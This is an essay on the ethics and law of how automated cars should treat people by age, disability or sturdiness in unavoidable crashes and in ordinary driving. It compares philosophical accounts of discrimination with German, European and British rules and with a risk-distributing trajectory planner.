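*Is Discrimination Harmful?* raises a problem for the harm-based account of discrimination that applies directly to the brakeless car. Harming people normally means making them worse off, but if the discriminatory act kills its victim, it is unclear who is left to be worse off. The article argues that the harm-based account can find a harm here only by relying on controversial metaphysics, while accounts based on mental states or social meaning avoid the problem. A common and reasonable answer is that death harms people by depriving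 them of the life they would have had. But this answer makes the death of a man with 8 years left a much smaller harm than the death of a woman with 50, which gives anyone who defends the account this way another reason to spare the young.

### Standing, freedom and basic goods

In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in several ways, each enough to wrong them, so it is a mistake to look for a single wrong. Discrimination can subordinate a group, giving it a lower standing in society, with less power, less attention to its complaints, and arrangements that suit everyone else. It can take away deliberative freedom, the freedom to make decisions about one's life without always having to treat some trait as a drawback. It can also deny people a basic good, one they need to be, and be seen as, full participants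 in society.

The woman of 30 at the kerb loses none of these when the car slows only for the child. The old man has a stronger complaint. If he knew that in an emergency cars would hit him rather than someone younger, he would have to think about his age whenever he planned to cross a busy road, and he might stop going out. Safe use of the streets is plausibly a basic good, for the reasons tenBroek gave about blind people. It is less certain that old people are a subordinated group, since many are wealthy or hold high office.

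The ventilator rule looks wrong on every count, but the scarcity of ventilators complicates that judgment. One patient will go without whatever the hospital does, and a patient who lost a coin toss would also lack life-saving treatment. The wrong must therefore lie in the hospital's reason for choosing, which Moreau would trace to the lower standing of disabled people. Her idea of deliberative freedom also has a limit, since nobody has a right to that freedom where it would unduly set back other people's interests. The young woman in front of the brakeless car can say that she may die for the sake of the old man's peace of mind.

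Hellman objects, in *Three ways of failing to treat others as equals*, that the lost freedom and denied goods in Moreau's account both come down to unfair subordination. If that is right, the account gives healthy people of 30 no complaint against a car that always hits people of their age because they are sturdy and likely to survive, since they are not a subordinated group. Moreau replies that each wrong can occur without the others. On that view, people of 30 could object that they too must now plan their lives around their age. Sangiovanni's more basic worry, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, is that Moreau never explains when and why subordination is wrong. If the explanation is harm or disrespect, the account faces the earlier disputes about those ideas again.

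### When nobody is prejudiced

A car has no contempt for old people and no beliefs about their moral worth. This makes little difference to the accounts of Hellman, Lippert-Rasmussen and Moreau, because a rule can demean, harm or exclude people even if nobody is hostile to them. The accounts of Alexander, Arneson and Eidelson depend on someone's beliefs or deliberation, and the obvious people to examine are the car's designers.

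The designers' attitudes are enough if they wrote the rule themselves. Designs like the one by Evans and colleagues can weight people's claims to safety by age group, so somebody has to set the weight for people over 75. That person deliberates about whose interests count, and the car carries out the decision.

Software that learns from data is a harder case. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* describes an Amazon program for screening job applicants that marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". This could happen without anyone at Amazon thinking less of women. A driving system might likewise learn to leave wheelchair users less room because its training data contained so few of them.

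Eidelson's account covers part of this problem, because respect includes trying to find out what people's interests are. A company that never tests its cars around wheelchair users has not tried. If a company tests thoroughly and still misses a fault, it has disrespected nobody. On his account, a pedestrian its car then hits is the victim of an accident or a defect, even if the same thing keeps happening to people in wheelchairs. Designers can therefore show disrespect through the rules they write and the faults they neglect to look for, but not through other faults.

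Discrimination can also be identified by what caused the disadvantage, without reference to attitudes. Engineers can replay a scene in simulation, change the pedestrian's age from 80 to 30 and see whether the car behaves differently. Sangiuliano describes an objection to such tests by the philosopher Lily Hu, who asks what else should stay the same. The test may find no age discrimination if the 30-year-old walks as slowly as the 80-year-old, but some if he walks briskly. Engineers must therefore first decide whether a slow walk is part of being old, which is close to the question the test was meant to answer. Even a clear result would show only that the car discriminates in the neutral sense. To show that the discrimination is wrongful, they would still need an account based on harm, meaning or standing.

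### Declining to assess people

All these accounts assume that people are moral equals. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Carter (2011) asked in what sense they are, given how much they differ in reasoning, self-control and every other capacity that might earn them respect. He answered that everyone whose basic capacities as an agent fall within a normal range has the same status, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it. Respecting people then means treating them as "opaque", which is to attend to their outward features as agents without examining the capacities behind them.

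Carter (2022), in *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*, describes this as "evaluative abstinence", a refusal to act on evaluations of people's basic capacities. A person can abstain in this way while knowing that capacities differ. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, accepts that the differences exist but holds that a person's status should not depend on them. Carter argues that opacity suits only contexts in which we already tend to favour treating people as equals.

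This seems to give defenders of the asymmetry what they want. Personal attributes could be used to adjust a patient's dose or to set a car's speed as it passes a child. When the brakes fail or the ventilators run out, the car or the hospital would have to ignore those attributes.

Carter's abstinence fits less well than it seems, because it concerns capacities for agency. It would stop a car from comparing pedestrians' intelligence, and a hospital from refusing a ventilator because of a mild intellectual disability, but it doesn't directly cover bones, lungs or remaining years of life. The man of 80 and the patient in the wheelchair may be excellent agents, and choosing against them doesn't require assuming otherwise.

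Children raise a different problem. A car that slows because a six-year-old can't judge traffic has assessed her capacities as an agent. If this is acceptable because she falls below the normal range, then she also lacks the equal status that comes with being in that range, and opacity doesn't protect her when the brakes fail. A defender could base her status on something else, such as the adult she will become, but would need another theory of equality.

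Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, distinguishes two versions of the requirement to treat people as opaque. One binds only the state in its dealings with citizens, while the other also binds individuals but is stricter for the state. Under the first, a public hospital or a regulator that writes rules for dilemmas must treat people as opaque, but a private carmaker that sets its own rules need not.

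Even if opacity covered physical traits and bound everyone, we would still need to explain why a car may look more closely at people in ordinary driving but not in a dilemma. A natural explanation is that the car assesses the child at the kerb to protect her, whereas in a dilemma it would use what it learned against one of the people involved. This is plausible, but it restates the asymmetry more than it justifies it.

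### Which premises the asymmetry needs

Every account allows the car to slow down for a child if it does so because she is in danger. The accounts differ on when it is wrong to steer at the 80-year-old man because of his age, and on whether the car may instead steer at the 30-year-old woman because she is more likely to survive the impact.

| Account | Steering at the man for his age is wrong if | Steering at the woman for her sturdiness |
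|---|---|---|
| Alexander | the designers think he has less moral worth | Not wrong in itself |
| Eidelson | his interest in surviving is as great as hers | Not wrong if her interests get equal weight |
| Hellman | the rule marks old people as inferior in that society | Probably not wrong, as it carries no insult |
| Lippert-Rasmussen | fear and stigma outweigh the extra life saved | Usually wrong, as she has more life to lose |
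| Moreau | it lowers old people's standing, limits how they live or keeps them off the streets | Wrong only if it limits her life in a similar way |
| Carter | opacity extends to age and remaining years | Wrong only if opacity extends to physical strength |

Eidelson's account most directly supports the asymmetry between adjusting care and ranking lives, because if everyone's interests have equal weight, a car may slow for a child but may not count an old man's injuries for less. The account depends on the premise that people have an equal interest in staying alive, however long they have left. Hellman's and Moreau's accounts don't need that premise, but they depend on facts about a society, and those facts support a stronger objection to ranking disabled people's lives lower than to ranking old people's lives lower.

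The German Ethics Commission's ban goes further than any of this because it also protects the sturdy young woman. She can't easily claim that the car's programming reflects a low opinion of her, insults her or is part of a society that keeps her down. Her best complaint is that her strength is being used as a reason to injure her, and most theories of discrimination don't account for that wrong.

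## What do the rules for automated cars require?

The ban that protects the sturdy young woman comes from German constitutional law rather than a theory of discrimination. The rules on age, numbers and bystanders follow from a judgment about whether anyone may sacrifice one innocent person to save another. German and European lawmakers have since adopted a narrower version of the ban. The same laws require automated cars to take account of some of the traits the ban covers.

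### Fourteen members and twenty rules

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to write ethical guidelines for the technology, and it first met in September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the ADAC motoring club, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 the commission published 20 non-binding rules.

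Rule 5 covers driving before anything has gone wrong. Engineers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise, for example by limiting cars to roads they can handle, improving sensors and brakes, and warning people who are in danger. Cars should drive defensively, "posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". The rule doesn't list who is vulnerable, but the commission's ban on using personal features applies only to unavoidable accidents, so a designer may use a child's age to follow rule 5.

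Rule 7 puts people before animals and property. If a car can avoid injuring someone by hitting a parked van or a dog, it must do so. The members knew that a crash that damages only property could still lead to people getting hurt, for example by causing an oil spill from a road tanker or cutting off a city's electricity. They kept the rule because it would work in most cases and no software could yet predict such consequences reliably.

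Rule 8 covers choices between one human life and another. The commission thought these depend too much on the particular situation for anyone to program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It relied on a distinction in German criminal law between acting unlawfully and being culpable. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court that looks back at the circumstances may decide that the driver was not culpable. A programmer writes her instruction in advance, not in an emergency, and for a situation she will never see, so she can't use the court's leniency towards the driver as a guide to what to write.

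According to rule 8, there is no formula for the right choice, but rule 9 excludes some of the wrong ones. The first of its four sentences strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. The word "distinction" makes this broad enough to protect the woman of 30 as well as the man of 80.

The second sentence forbids offsetting victims against one another, so nobody may justify one person's death by pointing to the people it saved. Under the third, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The members devoted much of their reasoning to explaining why these two sentences are consistent, despite appearing to contradict each other.

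Under the fourth sentence, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. A car may not mount the pavement and kill a passer-by to save its own passengers. The rules are less clear about what the passengers must accept. The commission describes a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead and can avoid them only by going over a cliff. Under rule 9, the car may not favour them because they are children. The members also held that nobody can oblige a car's user to give up their life for others, but they never stated what this car should do. They objected mainly to the programmer making the choice, because a stranger would then be deciding to risk the passenger's life, whereas a driver who goes over the cliff makes that decision for himself.

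The first and third sentences can also conflict. The commission explains that programming to limit harm would mean choosing damage to property over injury, injury over death, and fewer victims over more. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old man would die in 60% of collisions and the young woman in 20%. In 100 such dilemmas, a car that always hit the woman would cause 20 deaths, and a car that chose at random would cause about 40. Choosing injury over death therefore means hitting the woman. But the prediction that she will survive is based on her physical constitution, which the car may not use. The first sentence is a strict prohibition, while the third only describes something that may be justifiable, so the prohibition should take precedence, even though about 20 more people would die.

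### Hijacked planes and vaccinations

The commission cited a Federal Constitutional Court judgment of 15 February 2006 to defend the ban on offsetting victims. The court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act that had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if terrorists were about to use it as a weapon. According to the commission's summary, the state may not sacrifice innocent people for the sake of other potential victims, because that would treat them as mere instruments. The judgment protects passengers who would probably have had only minutes to live, which makes it hard to argue that a man with 8 years left has a weaker claim to protection than a woman with 50.

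The members compared this with the ban on torturing prisoners, one of the few acts that a modern constitution forbids whatever the consequences. They acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute the judgment, but thought lawmakers should follow it.

They then argued that programming a car differs from ordering a plane shot down, because the official who gives that order knows who will die, whereas an engineer writes software for future accidents that could involve anyone. Programming that minimizes the number of victims could therefore respect human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution protects, provided that it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The rule would then be in the interest even of people who later die because of it. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few recipients, but nobody knows in advance who they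 will be, and everyone has reason to want the protection.

Suppose a car without brakes will hit either a group of three people or one person walking alone. If the software tosses a coin, each of the four has a 50% chance of being hit. If it always steers at the person alone, and each of the four is equally likely to be that person, everyone's chance falls to 25%. But if one of them is a widower who always walks alone, the rule raises his risk from 50% to 100% and lowers everyone else's to zero. The commission's condition then fails. On real roads, it can hold only if people swap places often enough.

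The condition also helps to explain the ban on personal features, although the members didn't make this connection. If cars steered at men rather than women, every man would know beforehand that the rule was against him. People with lasting disabilities would know the same about a rule that disfavored them. The explanation works less well for age, since most people are young and later old. Someone who is now 20 might gain from a rule that protects the young and accept the greater risk at 80, but someone who is already 80 when the rule begins would get only the risk.

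The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classified killing or seriously injuring anyone as wrong "without exception". A manufacturer may program its cars to cause as few deaths as possible, but each death they cause is still a wrong. To explain this, the commission compared such a car to an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The death is a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything it reasonably could to prevent it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the airbag malfunctioned, whereas a car that steers at one person to spare several is doing what its engineers programmed it to do.

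The commission reported that it had not reached a consensus "in every respect" on cases in which several lives are already in immediate danger, and it asked for further study. The brakeless car is such a case, so the disagreement applies to it. If a car is heading for five people and could swerve onto a pavement where one person is standing, that person is safe until the car turns, and the ban on offsetting protects them. If the car will hit one of two groups whatever it does, everyone is already in danger, and it seemed reasonable to the commission to require the action that kills the fewest people. But the disagreement was about the number of lives, and the commission did not suggest that age or strength could decide between two people.

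### One car under two German laws

Germany's road traffic regulation, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), requires drivers to behave towards children, older people and people who need help in a way that rules out endangering them, especially by slowing down and being ready to brake (section 3(2a)). This standard is demanding, and the regulation uses the same wording for changing lanes, reversing and pulling out of a driveway. Other precautions don't depend on personal traits. For example, a driver overtaking a pedestrian or cyclist in a town must normally leave at least 1.5 metres.

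Cars without a driver come under the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which lawmakers have amended many times. The federal government proposed the relevant sections in order to move driverless cars from trials to regular operation in approved areas, as the Bundesregierung's bill on autonomous driving explains. Section 1e(2) lists what the car's equipment must be able to do. Under number 2, it must comply with the traffic rules that apply to drivers, and it must have a system for avoiding accidents that meets three requirements:

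- It must aim to avoid and reduce damage.
- If the car cannot avoid damaging one or another of several legally protected interests, it must consider how important each is, with human life first.
- If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not apply any further weighting by personal characteristics.

The duty to follow traffic rules includes taking special care around older people. So when a driverless car approaches the man of 80, it has to recognise that he is or may be old, and slow down. If its brakes then fail and it cannot avoid endangering either him or the young woman, it must not give his age any weight. Both duties come from the same numbered item of one paragraph.

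These rules don't contradict each other, because they concern different decisions. An engineer could pass an estimate of age to the software that sets the speed and withhold it from the software that chooses an emergency manoeuvre. A planner that ignores age completely, such as the one Geisslinger and colleagues built, could satisfy the ban but would need an additional rule for slowing down around old people. A car that slowed down for every healthy adult as if they were old could break another rule, because the traffic regulation also forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that the car obstructs traffic.

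The Act's ban is narrower than the commission's. It applies only when human lives are in danger, so it doesn't cover a choice between breaking one person's leg and breaking another's. It forbids weighting by personal attributes, while the commission forbade any distinction based on them. The paragraph also has no rule on the number of victims or on sacrificing uninvolved people.

This matters to the woman of 30. Suppose the software predicts that a collision would kill the old man but only break the woman's leg. Because the car must put life before bodily injury, it should steer at her. The ban on weighting would not apply, since only one life is at stake. But the software can make this prediction only by taking the man's age into account, and it is unclear whether lawmakers meant to allow that. The Act defines several technical terms but not "personal characteristics", and someone who reads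 it together with the commission's rule 9 could conclude that age must stay out of the prediction too. The phrase "no further weighting" slightly favours the narrower reading, because it suggests a ban on ranking lives against each other once the car has put life above everything else. In terms of the formula for expected harm, the Act clearly forbids unequal values of w but leaves open whether a car may use age to estimate p and h.

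A human can't easily take over the choice. The Act requires a person called the Technical Supervision to monitor each car remotely and approve unusual manoeuvres, for instance when the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. Waiting for this approval would be far too slow in a crash. The car must also check any manoeuvre that this person orders and refuse it if it would endanger people.

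Enforcement depends largely on the manufacturer, which must declare that the car meets all these requirements before the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants a permit. After an accident or a near miss, the car's keeper must have a record of data including its speed, position, acceleration and software version, and the weather. The list doesn't expressly include how the car classified the people around it. An investigator could therefore establish that a car had steered towards a young woman but not be able to tell from the listed data whether it had detected her age.

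A recent revision of the Act kept the ban. In January 2026 the Bundesregierung (2026) introduced a bill that left section 1e(2) unchanged but allowed cars with an EU approval to operate without a separate German permit. In March the Bundestag's transport committee (2026) recommended changes to other parts of the bill. The amending law is dated 12 May 2026, according to the German ordinance on approving autonomous vehicles (2022), which the law also changed. European rules on traits have thus become more important for cars on German roads.

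### The European experts' alternative

The expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 (Bonnefon and colleagues) deliberately went further than the German commission. It wanted automated cars to correct existing inequalities in danger as well as avoid creating new ones. Human drivers have made the roads more dangerous for some people than for others, and pedestrians and cyclists have had to adapt. Under the group's Recommendation 5, automated cars should adapt to pedestrians and cyclists instead.

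The group measures inequality by comparing the harm a category of people suffers with the time they spend on the road. If cyclists account for 5% of the hours people spend on the road but 15% of deaths, they suffer three times their share. A regulator could require manufacturers to show how their cars will reduce this ratio. The group suggests similar treatment might suit young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired sight. It also suggests this for pedestrians in large groups, because a car may not detect someone hidden behind the others.

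It sets three conditions for such extra care. The car must be able to detect the people concerned and respond to them accurately and reliably. There must be evidence that they suffer high harm relative to their exposure. And making them safer must not raise the total harm to any other category of road user above its current baseline.

The first condition matters most for traits that are hard to see. A car can recognise a wheelchair more easily than poor eyesight. If it often mistakes short adults for children, it will slow down for the wrong people and may not slow down for tall children. The German duty of care around older people has no such condition, so a carmaker whose software can't reliably judge age must still comply.

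The evidence is also hard to obtain. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that conclusive statistics on the safety of automated cars might take decades, because deaths and injuries are so rare per kilometre and there are still so few of these cars. Researchers can use existing crash records to see who is in most danger from human drivers. But to learn whether automated cars have reduced the danger for blind pedestrians, they would need far more data than for pedestrians as a whole.

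The last condition is weaker than it first appears, as another invented example shows.

| Deaths per year | Today | Automated cars with the same room for everyone | Automated cars with extra room for cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Car occupants | 50 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 70 | 45 | 46 |

Giving cyclists extra room saves five of them but kills six more car occupants, perhaps because cars move closer to oncoming traffic. If the current baseline means the harm on today's roads, the policy passes, because 36 deaths are still fewer than 50. A designer who gave every death the same weight would reject it. The group says that giving cyclists more room does not put a greater value on their safety, which is true as long as the extra room prevents at least as many deaths as it causes. If it causes more deaths than it prevents, the policy needs a different defence, such as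 the view that spreading danger more evenly is fairer even if slightly more people die.

Recommendation 6 treats dilemmas as the extreme end of ordinary risk management. The group thinks it may be ethically and legally impermissible to let a car actively choose a particular person to hit, but it doesn't prescribe the right outcome for every dilemma. It considers the car's behavior acceptable by default if the car followed the principles of risk distribution throughout the sequence that led to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

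One reason for this approach is that it may be hard to identify when ordinary driving becomes a dilemma. A car constantly makes small trade-offs between risks, and it is usually uncertain who would be hurt and how badly. The German rules depend on identifying that moment, because they require the car to consider a trait in ordinary driving but forbid it from considering the same trait in a dilemma.

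The European approach avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose a car leaves extra room for the old man because he is frail, which brings it closer to the young woman. When its brakes fail, the program keeps steering away from him and the car hits her. On the group's view, this outcome could be acceptable because it resulted from a fair distribution of risk. The German commission would object if his age still influenced the steering, because that would be distinguishing between people by a personal feature in an unavoidable accident. The woman might also reasonably ask why it matters to her whether the car swerved towards her at the last second or had been giving the man more room all along.

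### Binding European rules and a British draft

The European Commission (2022) adopted binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles, using wording close to the German Act's. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". It also may not put the lives of people inside the car above those of people outside. The car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of the "vulnerability of road users involved". As in Germany, the car must also follow the traffic rules of the country it drives in.

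The two provisions are harder to separate than the two German duties, because both are about emergencies. The easiest way to reconcile them is to read vulnerability as depending on how someone is travelling. Elsewhere the regulation gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, and cycling is an activity rather than a trait. On this reading, a car may take account of a cyclist's lack of a metal shell around her, but not that she is 80. Wheelchair users are harder to classify. The regulation lists them with bicycles and scooters among the road users that a car must detect, but for most of them the way they travel also reveals a disability.

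The regulation does name a trait in one place. Cars that park themselves must pay special attention to avoiding pedestrians, "and in particular" children and prams. The European Commission (2026) has since revised several definitions in the regulation, including the one for automated parking.

The regulation's technical requirements also show why slowing down early helps to prevent dilemmas. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour generally has to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps into the road at least 1.41 seconds ahead of it, or about 20 metres, provided that the pedestrian was visible shortly beforehand. At 30 kilometres per hour, the limit is 0.94 seconds, or about 8 metres. A car that slows from 50 to 30 because it has seen a child at the kerb therefore has about 12 metres less road in which it might be unable to stop.

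The minimum tests are less helpful to children. A car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 kilometres per hour, a brisk walk. If someone crosses faster and the car can no longer avoid them, the car may switch to reducing the force of the impact, as long as the manufacturer can show that this is safer. A child who runs into the road may well be going faster than 5 kilometres per hour, though manufacturers must also consider other foreseeable dangers.

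The British government has so far written only about adjusting care. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding whether a car may drive itself. The government published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to BIBA (2026), a trade body for insurance brokers, the consultation was due to close on 9 September, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

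Under the seventh of the draft's ten principles, cars should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and be considerate around "children, older adults and disabled people more at risk", among others. Under the sixth, they should improve safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The sixth protects groups less firmly than the European experts' condition, because it seems to permit an increase that is not disproportionate. Ministers declined to set a numerical safety target, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. It will be harder still to find out whether one group, such as disabled pedestrians, has become less safe.

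None of the ten draft principles mentions dilemmas or forbids weighing lives by personal traits. When a safety risk occurs, the car should "seek to minimise the potential for harm". A manufacturer that took this literally could program a car to hit the woman of 30 if its brakes fail, because she is more likely to survive than the man of 80, a choice the German commission prohibited. If the manufacturer measured harm in years of life lost, it could program the car to hit the man instead, and the principles don't clearly rule out either choice.

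## Does the distinction survive when protecting one person endangers another?

German and European lawmakers allow a car to take more care around a child, but forbid it to weigh lives by age when it cannot avoid endangering someone. A car can easily follow both rules as long as the extra care delays its passengers by only a few seconds. But a car that moves over to give a child more room also moves closer to whoever is on its other side. The added danger on one trip is tiny, but over millions of trips it leads to a number of injuries, and who is injured depends partly on the pedestrians' ages. According to this objection, adjusting care for one person often means allocating harm to another.

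### Small risks over many trips

In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan treated this as a statistical version of the trolley problem. In the original, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967, a tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the statistical version, nobody faces certain death, and the software makes billions of small decisions about how much room to leave.

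*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) describes a car in a middle lane, with a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other. If the car gives the cyclist more room, it moves closer to the truck and puts its own passengers at more risk. The paper then compares two programs, using made-up numbers of deaths.

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
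| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Both programs save 80 lives, so a regulator who looked only at the total could not tell them apart. But program B saves 79 passengers and only one cyclist. This split could result from its cars keeping slightly further from trucks, even if its engineers never decided that cyclists matter less.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a similar example from a patent issued in 2014. An automated car on a freeway between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, "without anyone's consent". Goodall also considers a car that keeps a longer gap behind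 heavy vehicles because they do more damage in a crash. Such a car might hit more small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer. An engineer trying only to prevent injuries could therefore put poorer people at a disadvantage.

Goodall's examples of these choices include how much room a car should leave beside a pedestrian, and whether that should depend on the pedestrian's physical attributes. So the problem also applies to the extra care that the law requires for children and frail people.

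### More room for children, less for cyclists

In an invented example, cars on a street pass between children on the pavement and cyclists on the other side. A car that stays in the middle of its lane hits 10 children and 5 cyclists per million passes. If it moves away from children whenever it detects them, it hits 4 children and 7 cyclists, so the total falls from 15 to 11. If all the collisions are equally severe, a designer who gives everyone the same weight should make the car move away from the children.

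The car moves closer to the cyclists when the pedestrians are children, whereas it would have stayed in the middle for adults. As a result, it hits two more cyclists per million passes, even though nobody has ranked a child's life above a cyclist's.

The European experts would accept the extra room only if harm to cyclists stayed within its current baseline. The policy passes this test if human drivers now hit 8 cyclists per million passes, because the car would hit 7, but it fails if they hit 6. In that case, the designer could make the car move over half as far. Assuming the effects shrink in proportion, it would hit 7 children and 6 cyclists, which meets the baseline but means hitting three more children and one fewer cyclist than with the full move.

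It is hard to see why so much should depend on whether the baseline is 8 or 6. With a baseline of 8, a manufacturer can truthfully tell cyclists that they are safer than before. But they would have been safer if the car had stayed in the middle, and the extra room causes them the same two additional collisions with either baseline. A baseline is a reasonable way to ensure that every group shares in the benefits of automation, but it doesn't stop the car from allocating harm.

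Equal and unequal weights set different limits on shifting risk. If the extra room spared only one child for every two additional cyclists harmed, a car that weighted everyone equally would stay in the middle, but a car that gave children three times the weight would still move over. An auditor could look for this difference, so adjusting care remains distinct from ranking lives even when it shifts risk. The distinction between taking precautions and deciding who bears the harm is harder to defend.

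### A person of 25 and a person of 80

In another invented case, a car must hit either a woman of 25 or a man of 80. If hit, she would have a 10% chance of dying and he would have a 40% chance. She has 60 years left to live if she survives, and he has 9.

| Rule | Whom the car hits | Expected deaths | Expected years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | The woman of 25 | 0.10 | 6.0 |
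| Fewest years lost | The man of 80 | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| Coin toss | Either, with equal chances | 0.25 | 4.8 |

A designer can justify hitting the man only by counting the woman's death as more than four times as bad as his. That ranks lives, whether or not the remaining years are a good reason to do so. She is in the same position as the sturdy woman of 30 in front of the brakeless car. Equal weights and correct estimates are enough to direct the car at her, so a rule against ranking lives does not protect her.

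The two-part position protects her, but it leaves something like the coin toss. In 1,000 such cases, a car that always hit the younger person would kill about 100 people, all of them young. A car that tossed a coin would kill about 50 young people and 200 old ones. The position therefore leads to about 50 fewer deaths among the young and 200 more among the old. Such cases may be so rare that the real number of deaths is close to zero, but a defender still has to explain why this result is right when they occur.

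The coin gives both people the same 50% chance of being hit, but the woman's overall risk of death is 5% and the man's is 20%. To make those risks equal, the car would have to hit her in 80% of cases and him in 20%. Each would then face an 8% risk of death, and the expected number of deaths would fall from 0.25 to 0.16. Only a car that takes account of age can do this. The German commission wanted programming to reduce everyone's risk "in equal measure", but it didn't say whether it meant the risk of a collision or the risk of death.

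### The motorcyclist with a helmet

Goodall's best-known example involves helmet use rather than age. An automated car must collide with one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car programmed to maximise safety will always hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find that unfair. Goodall concludes that the car should perhaps ignore some information, or that maximising safety is too simple an aim.

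Part of the unfairness is that the car puts the rider at greater risk because she chose to take a precaution. Even so, the rule gives a sensible rider little reason to stop wearing a helmet. Suppose a helmet reduces the chance of dying in a crash from 30% to 20%, and riders have 1,000 ordinary crashes for every such dilemma. Helmets then save 100 lives in the ordinary crashes, while the rule adds, on average, less than one death in the dilemma.

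The woman of 25 did nothing to earn her strong bones, so she can't complain of being punished for prudence. But she and the rider can both object that they are in the car's path only because they can take the blow better than somebody else. If that is a good objection for the rider even though the incentive hardly matters, it should be a good objection for the woman too.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary driving. A car that always left a little more room for riders without helmets would pass closer to helmeted riders, and after enough trips some of them would die as a result. Anyone who accepts the rider's complaint in the dilemma needs a reason to reject it in ordinary driving.

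### Inside a planner that ignores age

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published shows how a car can distribute risk deliberately. It repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible paths from the car's present position and estimates the risk to every road user on each one.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. If a path exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, the car may take it only when no better path exists. For example, the car has to stay behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous.
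3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level available.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one moment and starts again.

To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where each road user will probably go and how uncertain that prediction is. The harm by which the planner multiplies this probability depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes the person's speed:

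speed change of A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The researchers used a curve they had fitted to American crash records to convert this change in speed and the area of impact into a harm between 0 and 1. Because the probability of a collision varies along a path, the planner uses the highest risk at any moment.

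In step 3, the planner combines four principles:

cost of risk = a × average risk + b × average gap between people's risks + c × worst possible harm − a × discount for responsibility

The numbers a, b and c determine how much each principle matters, and they are the same whoever is on the road. The average keeps total risk low. The gap makes the planner less likely to put most of the danger on one person. The term for the worst harm does not account for how likely that harm is, so the researchers allow a discount on it. The discount for responsibility applies to people who break traffic rules and, to a small extent, to drivers of heavy vehicles because of the danger they bring to the road. The fifth principle is the maximum acceptable risk in step 2.

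These principles can conflict. In an invented example, two people face risks of 0.05 and 0.02 on one path, and both face 0.05 on another. Suppose the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, nobody is at fault, and a and b are both 1. The first path scores 0.035 for the average plus 0.03 for the gap, or 0.065 in total. The second scores 0.05 for the average and nothing for the gap. The planner would choose the second path, which has the lower score, even though it makes one person worse off and nobody better off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and most regard it as a serious objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Geisslinger and colleagues made sure that the car never raises a culpable person's risk without any benefit, but the equality term can still raise an innocent person's risk in this way. A smaller b would prevent it in this case.

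Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, one objection raised in the debate over the planner was that some of its principles had been taken out of context and could conflict with one another.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some based on recorded traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish version that considered only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the ethical version put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much less risk than the selfish version did, while the car's own risk was similar. The evidence from the simulated collisions was weaker, since the total harm to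 others was about the same under both versions. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the researchers could not test the principle of responsibility.

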